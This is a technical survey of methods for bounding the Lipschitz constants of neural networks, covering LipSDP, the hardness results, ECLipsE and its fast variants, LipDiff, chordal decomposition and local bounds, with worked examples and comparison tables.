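A function is invertible on its range if different inputs always give different outputs. Strong monotonicity, δxᵀδy ≥ μ‖δx‖² with μ > 0, guarantees this. A plain feedforward network with slopes in [0, 1] can never pass the test, because the class also contains constant activations, which make the whole network constant. The test can succeed if the network adds its input to its output, as residual networks do. Only the expression for δy changes. For y = x + p − 0.8q, with p and q as before,

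δxδy − 0.2δx² = δp(δx − δp) + 0.8δq(δx − δq) + δp² + 0.8(δx − δq)²,

so the function is strongly monotone with μ = 0.2 for all biases. A common test for residual networks requires the part added to x to have a Lipschitz constant below 1. Here that part, p − 0.8q, can have slope 1, so the common test fails.

Contraction means that f brings any two points closer together, so that repeated application of f makes all trajectories converge. The distance may be a weighted one, with squared length δxᵀPδx for a matrix P whose form is positive at every nonzero vector. The map

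f(x₁, x₂) = (2φ(x₂), 0.2φ(x₁))

can double Euclidean distances. But for the squared distance δx₁² + 10δx₂², the outputs satisfy

4δw₂² + 0.4δw₁² ≤ 0.4(δx₁² + 10δx₂²),

where w₁ = φ(x₁) and w₂ = φ(x₂), so each application reduces the squared distance by at least 60%. For a fixed rate, P enters the matrix linearly, and the program can search for it together with the weights of the neurons.

### Why an exact answer is hard

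LipSDP gives an upper bound because computing the exact Lipschitz constant is intractable in general. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of n neurons, the Jacobian is W₁SW₀ wherever the network is differentiable, where S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. If every pattern of active neurons can occur, the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of W₁SW₀ over all 2ⁿ patterns. The norm is a convex function of the diagonal entries of S, and a convex function on a cube can have many local maxima, so improving a pattern step by step may not lead to the best one.

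*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) shows that deciding whether the Lipschitz constant of such a network is at most a given number is *NP-hard*, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve every problem in NP efficiently. The proof reduces a known NP-hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over a cube, to this one.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that for networks with two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the Lipschitz constant within a fixed factor. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method, including LipSDP, can guarantee a bound within, say, 100 times the true constant for every such network.

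Computing the Lipschitz constant is easier when a network has few inputs, but only to a degree. A network with d inputs and at most n neurons in each of k hidden layers has on the order of n^(kd) linear regions, which an algorithm can go through one by one. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons give about 10⁸ regions with two inputs and 10⁴⁰ with ten. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm does fundamentally better than this enumeration. For networks that are convex functions of their input by construction, however, they compute the constant in the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of absolute values) in polynomial time.

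The difficulty is to find which patterns of slopes occur at some input, and then to find the worst one. LipSDP avoids the first problem by allowing every pattern, and it only bounds the worst case among them. For networks with one hidden layer, and with input changes measured by their largest entry, *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) proves that a related semidefinite program overestimates the worst case over independent slopes by a factor of less than 1.783. Allowing patterns that occur at no input can add a further overestimate, which has no such limit.

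### The cost of ignoring biases

LipSDP ignores the biases, so its bound must cover the worst case. Kuang, Xu and colleagues, in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, construct layers for which this is very costly. One of their examples, up to sign, is a layer of d neurons with alternating output weights,

f(x) = φ(x + b₁) − φ(x + b₂) + φ(x + b₃) − … − φ(x + b_d),

where d is even. Both weight matrices have norm √d, so the product of the norms is d. LipSDP gives d/2, with weight d/2 for every neuron. The table lists the true constant for ReLU with three choices of biases.

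| Biases | Slope of f | True constant | LipSDP | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1, … | d/2 between −1 and 1, otherwise 0 | d/2 | d/2 | d |
| −1, −2, −3, −4, … | alternates between 0 and 1 | 1 | d/2 | d |
| all equal | 0 | 0 | d/2 | d |

In the first row, all neurons with a positive output weight become active before any of the others, so their slopes add up. In the second row, positive and negative neurons become active alternately, so their slopes cancel almost immediately, and with 100 neurons the bound is 50 times too large. The error multiplies with depth. Applying the function from the second row three times gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but LipSDP returns a bound of 50³ = 125,000.

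Kuang and colleagues give a similar construction for tanh. For sinusoidal activations, whose slopes lie in [−1, 1], they use a sum of 2d neurons sin(x + bᵢ). If all biases are zero, the Lipschitz constant is 2d. If bᵢ = iπ, neighbouring terms cancel and the sum is zero everywhere. LipSDP gives the bound 2d in both cases, the same as the product of the norms.

The signs of a network's weights, like its biases, can make its Lipschitz constant much smaller than the computed bound. For example, ReLU(−1000 ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, because the inner ReLU is never negative and so the outer one never receives a positive input. The product of the norms is a million. LipSDP also gives a million, because its bound holds for any biases, and an outer bias of 1,000 would produce a slope of that size for x between 0 and 0.001.

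These layers are artificial, and the size of the effect in a trained network depends on how its neurons are arranged. The biases affect the bound only if the analysis limits the inputs to a region, in which case the biases determine which slopes each neuron can have. Alternatively, Kuang and colleagues propose using cosine and sine together as the activation. A phase shift then becomes a change in the weights, which the bound takes into account.

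### How much comes from rescaling

They also object that a much simpler method achieves part of LipSDP's improvement. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So for any diagonal matrix D with positive entries, replacing W₀, b₀ and W₁ with DW₀, Db₀ and W₁D⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged. But it changes the product of the weight matrices' norms, and a poor choice of D can make that product arbitrarily large.

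The rescaling does not affect the LipSDP-Neuron bound, because replacing T by D⁻¹TD⁻¹ compensates for it. The LipSDP-Layer bound can change, because that method requires equal weights within a layer and the compensated weights are generally not equal.

The scaling can also be chosen to make the product as small as possible. For the earlier network φ(2x + b₁) − φ(x + b₂), the squared product of the norms after rescaling by d₁ and d₂ is

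(4d₁² + d₂²)(1/d₁² + 1/d₂²) = 5 + 4d₁²/d₂² + d₂²/d₁².

The minimum is 9, at d₂² = 2d₁², so the bound falls from 3.16 to 3. LipSDP gives 2.

Kuang and colleagues tested the idea on a ReLU network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs, trained to at least 97% accuracy on handwritten digits. They used ECLipsE, which works through the LipSDP matrix layer by layer, as the semidefinite method.

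| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 26.78 | – |
| Product of norms after optimised rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

They conclude that more than half of the improvement comes from rescaling, which takes about a tenth of the time. This is right in absolute terms, since rescaling accounts for 4.84 of the total reduction of 8.90. In relative terms, rescaling and the semidefinite program contribute about equally, each lowering the bound by about 18%. Rescaling thus increases a classifier's guaranteed radius by 22%, and the semidefinite program increases it by another 23%.

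The timing depends on the solver, which Kuang and colleagues ran with a strict tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and up to 200,000 iterations per layer. They also say the gap almost vanishes in other cases, such as after training with an adaptive optimiser, but they give no figures.

The best rescaled product is itself a solution of LipSDP, for neurons with slopes in [−1, 1]. In that case α + β = 0, so the off-diagonal blocks vanish and the large matrix inequality splits into one inequality per weight matrix. With D₁² = 2T₁ and D₂² = 2T₂, these are

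‖D₁W₀‖ ≤ √ρ, ‖D₂W₁D₁⁻¹‖ ≤ 1 and ‖W₂D₂⁻¹‖ ≤ 1.

The smallest √ρ that the inequalities for slopes in [−1, 1] allow is the smallest product of norms over all rescalings. This also explains why the rescaled product is a valid bound for tanh, which does not scale like ReLU. LipSDP for slopes in [0, 1] never gives a larger bound, because its constraint implies the one for [−1, 1]. The only extra information it uses is that the slopes are never negative. If the optimiser found the best rescaling, this information accounts for the whole drop from 21.94 to 17.88.

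For one hidden layer, knowing that the slopes are nonnegative can at most halve the bound. If each entry of δw is no larger in absolute value than the corresponding entry of δv, then δw is the difference of (δv + δw)/2 and (δv − δw)/2, which both satisfy the constraint for slopes in [0, 1]. LipSDP's bound applies to each part, so the output changes by at most twice that bound per unit of input change. The layer with alternating signs reaches this limit, since rescaling cannot bring its product of norms below d and LipSDP gives a bound of d/2.

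With more hidden layers, such factors can multiply. Scaman and Virmaux studied an idealised case in which each weight matrix strongly amplifies a single direction and the directions are random. The product of the norms assumes that the output direction of each matrix matches the direction that the next one amplifies most. In wide layers, even the most favourable slopes in [0, 1] give only 1/π of a perfect match. If each matrix has rank one, LipSDP multiplies the product bound by 1/π for every hidden layer, while the best rescaling multiplies it by 2/π.

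With four hidden layers, the rescaled product is then about 16% of the original product, and LipSDP's bound is about 1% of the original product. Trained networks are less extreme because their matrices amplify several directions that are not independent.

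## Computing the bound for deep and wide networks

LipSDP puts every hidden neuron into one matrix inequality. With n hidden layers of m neurons, the matrix has about nm rows, and there are about nm weights to find. Interior-point methods, the standard solvers for semidefinite programs, solve a large system of linear equations at every step. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) put the number of operations LipSDP needs on the order of n⁴m⁴, so doubling either the depth or the width multiplies it by 16. By this count the growth with depth is polynomial, although Xu and Sivaranjani describe it as exponential in their later paper on local bounds.

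Memory is often the tighter limit. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, could not solve LipSDP for a small convolutional digit classifier on a server with 528 GB of memory. The matrix has 4,021 rows and takes about 0.13 GB to store, so the solver's intermediate calculations used nearly all of the memory.

### Splitting the matrix into overlapping blocks

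The LipSDP matrix is block-tridiagonal, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. A matrix with this pattern is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each involve only two consecutive layers. The earlier three-neuron network has the form

4δx² − 8δxδh + 8δh² − 4δhδp − 4δhδq + δp² + 2δpδq + 3δq².

Both pairs of layers share the term 8δh². Splitting it equally between them gives 4(δx − δh)² for one pair and (2δh − δp − δq)² + 2δq² for the other, both nonnegative.

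This technique is called chordal decomposition, after the type of graph that describes the pattern of nonzero entries. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* applies it to LipSDP and proves that the optimal value stays the same. For 50 layers of 50 neurons, the decomposition replaces one matrix of about 2,450 rows with 49 matrices of about 100 rows.

The decomposition increases the number of unknowns, since the solver must also determine how to divide each shared block. In this example, the 48 shared blocks add about 61,000 unknowns to the 2,450 weights. In the paper's experiments, the decomposition was much faster than LipSDP for networks of more than 20 layers, but not necessarily for those with 10 or fewer. The paper's reported improvement in the bounds from coupling neurons, by at least a factor of ten, is invalid because it relies on the false coupling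 constraint, as the paper acknowledges in a later footnote.

For GroupSort activations, the constraints of Pauli and colleagues contain no products of δv and δw, so the off-diagonal blocks are zero and the matrix splits without any extra unknowns. With two hidden layers, ρI − W₀ᵀT₁W₀, T₁ − W₁ᵀT₂W₁ and T₂ − W₂ᵀW₂ must be positive semidefinite.

### Replacing the inequality with an eigenvalue

Wang and colleagues replace the matrix inequality with a penalty for violating it. They call the new problem EP-LipSDP (EP stands for "exact penalty") and their program for solving it LipDiff.

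Take a network with one hidden layer and one output. It is enough to consider increments with ‖δx‖ ≤ 1, because scaling δx and δw together does not affect the slope constraints. For any nonnegative numbers ζ and γ and any diagonal matrix T of nonnegative weights, let

g = 2δy − ζ + γ(1 − ‖δx‖²) + 2δwᵀT(W₀δx − δw).

The last two terms are nonnegative, so 2δy ≤ ζ + g. Moreover, g is a quadratic form in the vector (1, δx, δw). Let C be its matrix and λ the largest eigenvalue of C, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Then g is at most λ times the squared length of the vector. Neuron i changes its output by at most the norm of row i of W₀. If aᵢ is the square of this norm, the squared length is at most 2 + a₁ + … + aₘ, and therefore

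2δy ≤ ζ + (2 + a₁ + … + aₘ)λ.

Half of the right side is a Lipschitz bound for any values of the unknowns. Wang and colleagues add the limits aᵢ as constraints and prove that the smallest value of the right side gives exactly the LipSDP bound. They also extend the result to deeper networks.

The only remaining restriction is that the unknowns must be nonnegative, so gradient descent can be used. Each step requires the largest eigenvalue of C. The Lanczos algorithm approximates this eigenvalue from products of C with vectors, which take little computation because most entries of C are zero.

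On a digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons, LipSDP gave a bound of 4.82 in 55 seconds, and LipDiff with exact eigenvalues gave 4.86 in 19 seconds. LipDiff's main advantage is that it can handle larger networks. For a convolutional network that classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR10, the LipSDP matrix has 22,529 rows. LipDiff lowered the bound for this network from 35.45, the product of the norms, to 14.82.

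The bound depends heavily on the starting point. Wang and colleagues start from values that reproduce the product of the norms, whereas a random start gave a bound of 1,732 for the same network. For AlexNet, a classifier for the much larger ImageNet collection, they still had to cut the network into parts and multiply the bounds of the parts. The resulting bound was 73% below the product of the norms.

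LipDiff did far worse in tests by Xu and Sivaranjani, where some of its bounds for random 50-layer networks were more than 10,000 times the product of the norms. In a deep network, the penalty factor contains the squared norms of all earlier weight matrices, so a tiny positive eigenvalue can add a huge amount to the bound. A run that starts at the product of the norms and keeps its best value cannot end above that product, so these tests must have departed from that procedure or had numerical errors.

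### ECLipsE: one layer at a time

ECLipsE takes advantage of the block-tridiagonal pattern by eliminating one layer after another. Divide the LipSDP form by ρ and let T₁ and T₂ now denote the weights divided by ρ. For two hidden layers, the form that must never be negative is

‖δx‖² − 2δw₁ᵀT₁(W₀δx − δw₁) − 2δw₂ᵀT₂(W₁δw₁ − δw₂) − ‖W₂δw₂‖²/ρ.

Completing the square in δx turns the first two terms into

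‖δx − W₀ᵀT₁δw₁‖² + δw₁ᵀM₁δw₁, with M₁ = 2T₁ − T₁W₀W₀ᵀT₁.

Now δx appears only in the square, and a suitable δx makes the square zero. The whole form is therefore never negative exactly when the rest is never negative. The matrix M₁ is the *Schur complement* of the δx block. If M₁ is positive definite, meaning that its form is positive at every nonzero vector, the same step eliminates δw₁ and leaves

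M₂ = 2T₂ − T₂Γ₂T₂, with Γ₂ = W₁M₁⁻¹W₁ᵀ.

What remains is the condition that M₂ − W₂ᵀW₂/ρ is positive semidefinite. The smallest ρ that satisfies it is the largest eigenvalue of W₂M₂⁻¹W₂ᵀ. For more layers, the recursion continues in the same way:

Mₖ = 2Tₖ − TₖΓₖTₖ, with Γₖ = Wₖ₋₁Mₖ₋₁⁻¹Wₖ₋₁ᵀ and M₀ = I.

The slope constraints and the completed squares imply that δwₖᵀMₖδwₖ ≤ ‖δx‖², so Mₖ describes an ellipsoid that contains every change in layer k that an input change of length 1 can cause. For such an input change, the next layer receives the change Wₖδwₖ, whose squared length is at most the largest eigenvalue of Γₖ₊₁.

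So far nothing is lost, but the best T₁ depends on all later layers. ECLipsE instead fixes the weights in order. For layer k, it finds the Tₖ that minimises the largest eigenvalue of Γₖ₊₁, which is the squared Lipschitz bound from the network's input to the input of the next layer. Equivalently, it maximises the number c for which

2Tₖ − TₖΓₖTₖ − cWₖᵀWₖ

is positive semidefinite. This expression is quadratic in Tₖ, but another Schur complement turns the condition into a linear matrix inequality with twice as many rows as the layer has neurons. The total cost is of the order of nm⁴, so it grows only linearly with depth.

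With one hidden layer, ECLipsE solves LipSDP exactly. With more hidden layers, it chooses each Tₖ using the next weight matrix but not the later ones. In the three-neuron example, the best weight for the first layer's single neuron is 1, which gives M₁ = 1. The second program then gives the weights 1/4 and 1/2 and the exact LipSDP bound of 2.

The original ECLipsE requires activation functions whose smallest slope is zero. ECLipsE-Gen-Local removes this restriction. Wang, Seiler and colleagues combine a similar decomposition with fast Lipschitz estimates to analyse networks inside control loops.

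### Closed formulas for the weights

The small programs are still slow for wide layers. ECLipsE-Fast avoids them by setting Tₖ = I/σ, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of Γₖ. Among all multiples of the identity, this choice gives the smallest bound on the length of δwₖ. The smallest eigenvalue of Mₖ is then 1/σ, and using only this eigenvalue would give the product of the norms as the bound. ECLipsE-Fast improves on that product by using the whole matrix, whose eigenvalues can reach 2/σ. Because no eigenvalue exceeds 2/σ, the improvement is at most a factor of √2 per hidden layer.

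Other choices of weights can do better. The matrix Mₖ is positive definite exactly when Tₖ⁻¹ − Γₖ/2 is. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* proves that any diagonal weights satisfying this condition at every layer give a valid bound, and proposes four formulas for the weights. In these formulas, γᵢⱼ are the entries of Γₖ and tᵢ is the weight of neuron i.

| Variant | Weights | Range of c |
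|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-SN (spectral) | tᵢ = c/σ | 0 < c < 2 |
| ECLipsE-GC (Gershgorin) | tᵢ = c/Σⱼ\|γᵢⱼ\| | 0 < c < 2 |
| ECLipsE-GCS (scaled Gershgorin) | tᵢ = cγᵢᵢ/Σⱼ\|γᵢⱼ\|γⱼⱼ | 0 < c < 2 |
| ECLipsE-Shift | 1/tᵢ = γᵢᵢ/2 + cμ, where μ is the norm of Γₖ/2 with its diagonal set to zero | c > 1 |

The GC variant uses Gershgorin's circle theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix is positive definite if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This variant replaces the eigenvalue calculation with simple sums. The GCS variant rescales the neurons before applying the theorem.

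In the three-neuron example, Γ₂ has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), with σ = 5 and row sums 6 and 3. ECLipsE-Fast gives both neurons the weight 1/5. The GC formula with c = 1.5 gives 1/4 and 1/2, which are the optimal weights. The next table uses the best c for the second layer of this example and the paper's values of c for the other networks.

| Method | Three-neuron example | Digit classifier, 100 neurons per layer | Digit classifier, 400 neurons per layer | Random network, 100 layers of 100 |
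|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 3.16 | – | – | 95.26 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.35 | 18.79 | 19.92 | 74.57 |
| ECLipsE-SN | 2.08 | 17.40 | 19.04 | 74.57 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 2.00 | 18.23 | 21.38 | 67.64 |
| ECLipsE-GCS | 2.34 | 17.71 | 19.92 | 91.33 |
| ECLipsE-Shift | 2.01 | 17.32 | 18.92 | 74.40 |
| ECLipsE | 2.00 | – | – | 57.73 |

No formula gives the smallest bound in every case. Since every value is a valid bound, the paper recommends computing all of them for several values of c and keeping the smallest. On the random network, the small semidefinite programs of ECLipsE still give a clearly lower bound than any formula.

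### Convolutional and residual layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of a signal or image. As an ordinary matrix, a layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image has 65,536 rows. One can avoid this matrix by treating position as time and the layer as a dynamical system that processes the signal from one end to the other.

Take the convolution yᵢ = uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁. Its state sᵢ = uᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry of the signal, and

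4uᵢ² − yᵢ² = 2sᵢ₊₁² − 2sᵢ² + (uᵢ − sᵢ)².

When we sum over all positions, the terms in s cancel except at the two ends. The first state is zero and the last one contributes a nonnegative amount, so the norm of the output is at most twice that of the input. The proof needs only a two-by-two matrix inequality, however long the signal is. With activation functions, the slope constraints enter the same inequality, with one weight per channel instead of one per neuron. Sharing the weights does not loosen the bound on a signal that wraps around at its ends, because shifting a solution along the signal gives another solution, and averaging all the shifted solutions gives one with equal weights at every position.

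Images need one state for the horizontal direction and one for the vertical. The resulting inequality is sufficient for a bound but not necessary, which can make the bound looser. Pooling layers also fit this scheme. For example, taking the maximum over non-overlapping windows never increases the distance between two inputs.

Another option is to cut large convolutional blocks into smaller ones, as *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) does. ECLipsE can handle a convolution only by treating it as a large fully connected layer.

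A residual layer adds its input to its output: xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Gφ(Fxₖ + b). If the large matrix lists only the outputs of neurons, these additions connect layers that are far apart and destroy the block-tridiagonal pattern. Tracking the state xₖ restores it. Let Pₖ be a positive semidefinite matrix for each layer, starting from P₀ = ρI. It is enough that

δxₖᵀPₖδxₖ − 2δwᵀT(Fδxₖ − δw) − δxₖ₊₁ᵀPₖ₊₁δxₖ₊₁

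is never negative, where δxₖ₊₁ = δxₖ + Gδw. Each condition involves only one residual layer. If the last matrix is the identity and the network outputs its last state, √ρ is a Lipschitz bound.

If every layer is the earlier function v − 2φ(v), the condition holds with Pₖ = Pₖ₊₁ = 1 and T = 2, so the bound is 1 for any number of layers. Adding the constants of the two branches instead gives a bound of 3 per layer, or 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten layers.

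### Speed and accuracy

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on random networks, using a laptop with a 12-core processor and 16 GB of memory.

| Network | Product of norms | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers of 100 | 0.346 | 0.276 in 789 s | 0.276 in 36 s | 0.310 in 0.07 s |
| 50 layers of 40 | 260.8 | 137.0 in 499 s | 137.4 in 28 s | 191.7 in 0.04 s |
| 100 layers of 100 | 95.3 | over 15 min | 57.7 in 189 s | 74.6 in 0.19 s |

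Fixing the weights layer by layer reduces accuracy by at most about 1% here. ECLipsE also does better than splitting the network into parts and multiplying their LipSDP bounds. For 50 layers of 150 neurons, its bound was 74% of the product of the norms and took 388 seconds to compute, while LipSDP-Neuron on five parts gave 76% in 451 seconds.

However, these random networks are an easy test. The paper describes their weights as normally distributed. If the weights were independent with mean zero, each hidden layer would reduce the ECLipsE-Fast bound, relative to the product of the norms, by a factor of about 0.78. After 50 layers, the bound would be less than 0.01% of that product, but the reported bound for 50 layers of 60 neurons is 81% of it. All-positive weights would explain this, because every layer would then amplify nearly the same direction and no contributions would cancel. The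 table is therefore good evidence about speed, but weak evidence about accuracy on networks where cancellation matters.

Positive weights would also explain why the Gershgorin variant does so well on the random network. The norm of a symmetric matrix with nonnegative entries lies between its smallest and largest row sums, so the row sums are good estimates. In a trained network, the entries have mixed signs, and the absolute values in a row can add up to much more than the norm, especially in wide layers.

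In the same experiments, CPLip is reported to be the most accurate method for small networks, but its bounds are almost exactly half the LipSDP-Layer bounds at every size, which suggests a missing factor of two.

The next table lists the largest networks that the papers handled without cutting them into parts.

| Method | Largest network | Share of the product of norms | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
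| Chordal decomposition | 50 layers of 50 | same as LipSDP | – | Intel i9-9940X, 125 GB |
| LipDiff | Convolutional, 22,529 rows | 42% | 46 min | GPU server, 528 GB |
| ECLipsE | 50 layers of 200 | 77% | 23 min | 12-core laptop, 16 GB |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 50 layers of 1,000 | 91% | 16 s | 12-core laptop, 16 GB |

The percentages come from different networks, so they do not rank the methods by accuracy.

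### Stopping early

LipDiff gives a valid bound at every step if the eigenvalue is exact or an overestimate. The Lanczos algorithm approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so the final value needs an exact calculation. On the CIFAR10 network, the variant that computed exact eigenvalues throughout reached its ten-hour limit with a bound of 18.52. This bound is valid but looser than the 14.82 that LipDiff found in 46 minutes.

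An interior-point solver for LipSDP or its chordal version offers no such guarantee, because its intermediate values may violate the matrix inequality. If the intermediate weights are positive, the ECLipsE recursion can repair them. Whenever the recursion produces an Mₖ that is not positive definite, multiplying Tₖ by a small enough positive number makes it so. The last step then returns a valid, though possibly loose, bound.

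ECLipsE can stop any of its small programs early in the same way, since the weights need only be admissible, not optimal. It gives no bound for the whole network until it reaches the last layer, but if it is stopped before then, ECLipsE-Fast can complete the remaining layers almost immediately.

Even the closed formulas usually need iteration to compute σ for a large matrix. The common power method approaches σ from below. In the hidden layers of ECLipsE-Fast, an underestimate is harmless as long as it is more than half the true value, because any weight below 2/σ is admissible. In the last step, where the eigenvalue is the squared bound, an underestimate would make the bound invalid.

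## Tighter bounds on a limited region of inputs

A global Lipschitz bound covers every pair of inputs, but the user of a classifier usually cares about one image and small perturbations of it. A *local* incremental constraint requires the quadratic inequality only for pairs of inputs in a chosen region. A multiplier that is valid on a region is also valid on any region inside it, so shrinking the region keeps every valid multiplier and may add new ones.

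The slopes of tanh, for example, fill the interval (0, 1] on the whole line. On the region from 1 to 2, they lie between 0.071 and 0.420. ReLU has only three cases:

- If the neuron's input is never negative on the region, its slope is exactly 1.
- If the input is never positive, the slope is exactly 0.
- If the input can have either sign, the slope interval is still [0, 1]. Such a neuron is *undecided*.

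In the first case, the slope constraint becomes −2t(δw − δv)² ≥ 0, so δw = δv. If no neuron is undecided, the network is affine on the region and a single matrix describes it.

Biases no longer drop out of the calculation, because they shift each neuron's input range towards or away from the kink at zero and so determine which of the three cases applies.

### The two-neuron network on a region

The earlier two-neuron network with ReLU activations,

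f(x) = ReLU(2x + b₁) − ReLU(x + b₂),

has the LipSDP bound 2 for all biases. On the region 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5, the bound depends on them:

| b₁, b₂ | Range of first input | Range of second input | Slopes of the neurons | Local bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | [1, 3] | [0.5, 1.5] | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 0, −1 | [1, 3] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 1 and [0, 1] | 2 |
| −4, 0 | [−3, −1] | [0.5, 1.5] | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| −4, −3 | [−3, −1] | [−2.5, −1.5] | 0 and 0 | 0 |

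All four bounds are exact. In the second row, δw₁ = 2δx, and the proof needs only the constraint on the undecided neuron:

4δx² − (2δx − δw₂)² = 4δw₂(δx − δw₂) + 3δw₂².

The optimum is harder to reach with a solver that keeps δw₁ as a separate variable. In the first row, with the same weight t > 1 for both neurons, the smallest ρ is t/(t − 1). This approaches 1 only as t grows without limit, and very large weights cause numerical errors. Xu and Sivaranjani state that some finite weight always achieves the optimum, but the second row is a counterexample because its bound reaches 2 only in the limit. In practice, they merge a layer into the next one if all its slopes are known. If only some are known, they give the neurons with known slopes 100 times the average weight of the others.

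### From input ranges to slope intervals

For a deeper network, the calculation goes through the layers in order:

1. Bound the input of each neuron over the region.
2. Convert this range into a slope interval.
3. Use the interval in that neuron's constraint.
4. Use the constraints found so far to bound the inputs of the next layer.

Hashemi and colleagues find all the ranges first and then solve one large semidefinite program. Their region is a box, with a separate interval for each input entry. The ranges in the first layer are exact. For later layers, they enclose each activation function between two straight lines over its range and take the highest and lowest values that the lines allow.

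For increasing activation functions, a simpler method is at least as good. If a neuron's input lies in [a, b], its output lies in [φ(a), φ(b)], and multiplying these intervals by the weights and adding them up gives the ranges for the next layer. The lines can't narrow these intervals, because at a and b the upper line is on or above φ and the lower line is on or below it. Lines help only if the algorithm traces them back through several layers, and this one does not.

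ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the method of Xu and Sivaranjani, uses balls instead of boxes and finds the ranges during the layer-by-layer recursion of ECLipsE. That recursion produces a matrix Γₖ for each layer, whose diagonal entry γᵢᵢ is a squared Lipschitz bound from the network's input to the input of neuron i. If this neuron receives the value c at the centre of a ball of radius r, its input stays in the interval

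[c − r√γᵢᵢ, c + r√γᵢᵢ].

The slope intervals of one layer therefore narrow the ranges of the next. The reasoning is not circular, because the first layer's ranges depend only on its weights and biases.

Interval arithmetic and the ball method lose information in different ways. Take ReLU(−1000 ReLU(1000x)), which is always zero, on the region from −1 to 1. The inner neuron's output lies in [0, 1000], so interval arithmetic shows that the outer neuron never receives a positive input, and the bound is 0. The ball method starts from the outer neuron's input at the centre, which is 0, and allows it to change by up to a million in either direction. The resulting range includes both positive and negative inputs, so the bound is a million.

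For ReLU(x + 5) − ReLU(x + 4) on the same region, interval arithmetic subtracts [3, 5] from [4, 6] and gets [−1, 3]. The ball method finds the exact value, 1, because both slopes are 1 and cancel. Both ranges are valid, so their intersection is too.

In the second step, the largest slope of tanh over a range is 1 if the range contains zero, and otherwise it is the slope at the end nearer to zero. The formula in the ECLipsE-Gen-Local paper always uses the nearer end, so for the range [−1, 1] it gives 0.42 instead of 1. ELU equals v for positive inputs and γ(eᵛ − 1) for negative ones, but the paper's formula wrongly gives it the same slope γ at all negative inputs. With the usual choice γ = 1, every neuron would then count as linear and all variants of the method would return the same bound. The reported bounds differ, so the experiments presumably used other formulas.

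The slope intervals can be narrower still if one input of every pair is fixed, for example as the original picture. Suppose a ReLU receives the value 1 for the original picture and values from −1 to 3 for the perturbed ones. The slope between two points in this range can be 0, but the slope between 1 and any other point is at least 1/2. Hashemi and colleagues' definition allows the two inputs to come from different sets, but they work out the intervals only for equal sets.

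### Does a narrower interval always help?

For the full semidefinite program it never hurts. The identity

δw(δv − δw) = 2(δw − δv/2)(δv − δw) + (δv − δw)²

shows this for the intervals [0, 1] and [1/2, 1]. Any proof that uses the wider interval also works with the narrower one, provided the weight doubles. Xu and Sivaranjani prove the general statement with the weights held fixed, which does not work, since the difference between the two forms takes both signs. The S-lemma repairs the proof by supplying the new weights.

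The guarantee does not extend to methods that choose the weights one layer at a time. A narrower interval can lead such a method to choose different weights in an early layer that turn out worse for later layers. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on 20 small random ReLU networks, the local method with one weight per neuron gave a larger bound than the global LipSDP-Neuron in 11 cases. Both bounds are valid on the region, so one can keep the smaller.

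### The first local experiments

A local bound holds only inside its region, so it cannot guarantee a radius larger than the region's. Let L(r) be the bound for radius r, and let d be the distance the scores must move before the label can change. The guaranteed radius is the smaller of r and d/L(r). Since L(r) usually grows with r, the best choice is the radius at which r = d/L(r).

Hashemi and colleagues searched for this radius around one handwritten digit. Their ReLU network had hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons and had already been trained for robustness. They measured a perturbation by the largest change it makes to any pixel. With 784 pixels, a change of ε in every pixel has Euclidean length 28ε.

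| Bound | Lipschitz constant | Guaranteed change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 14.38 | 0.028 |
| Local | 6.75 | 0.059 |

The local bound slightly more than doubles the guarantee, but this result is for a single picture. On random tanh networks, the same group found that the local bound approaches the global one as the region grows.

### ECLipsE-Gen-Local on deep networks

ECLipsE-Gen-Local has three variants. Two solve a small semidefinite program for each layer, one with a weight per neuron and the other with a single weight for the layer. The third uses a closed-form expression. Xu and Sivaranjani tested them on random leaky ReLU networks with 128 neurons per layer, using input balls of different radii centered at the same point.

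| Radius | 5 layers, weight per neuron | 30 layers, weight per neuron | 30 layers, weight per layer | 30 layers, closed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.4 × 10⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 6.6 × 10⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
| 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 6.8 × 10⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁶ |
| 0.008 | 0.30 | 0.0021 | 0.0069 | 2.7 × 10⁶ |
| 0.0016 | 0.235 | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 1.3 × 10⁶ |
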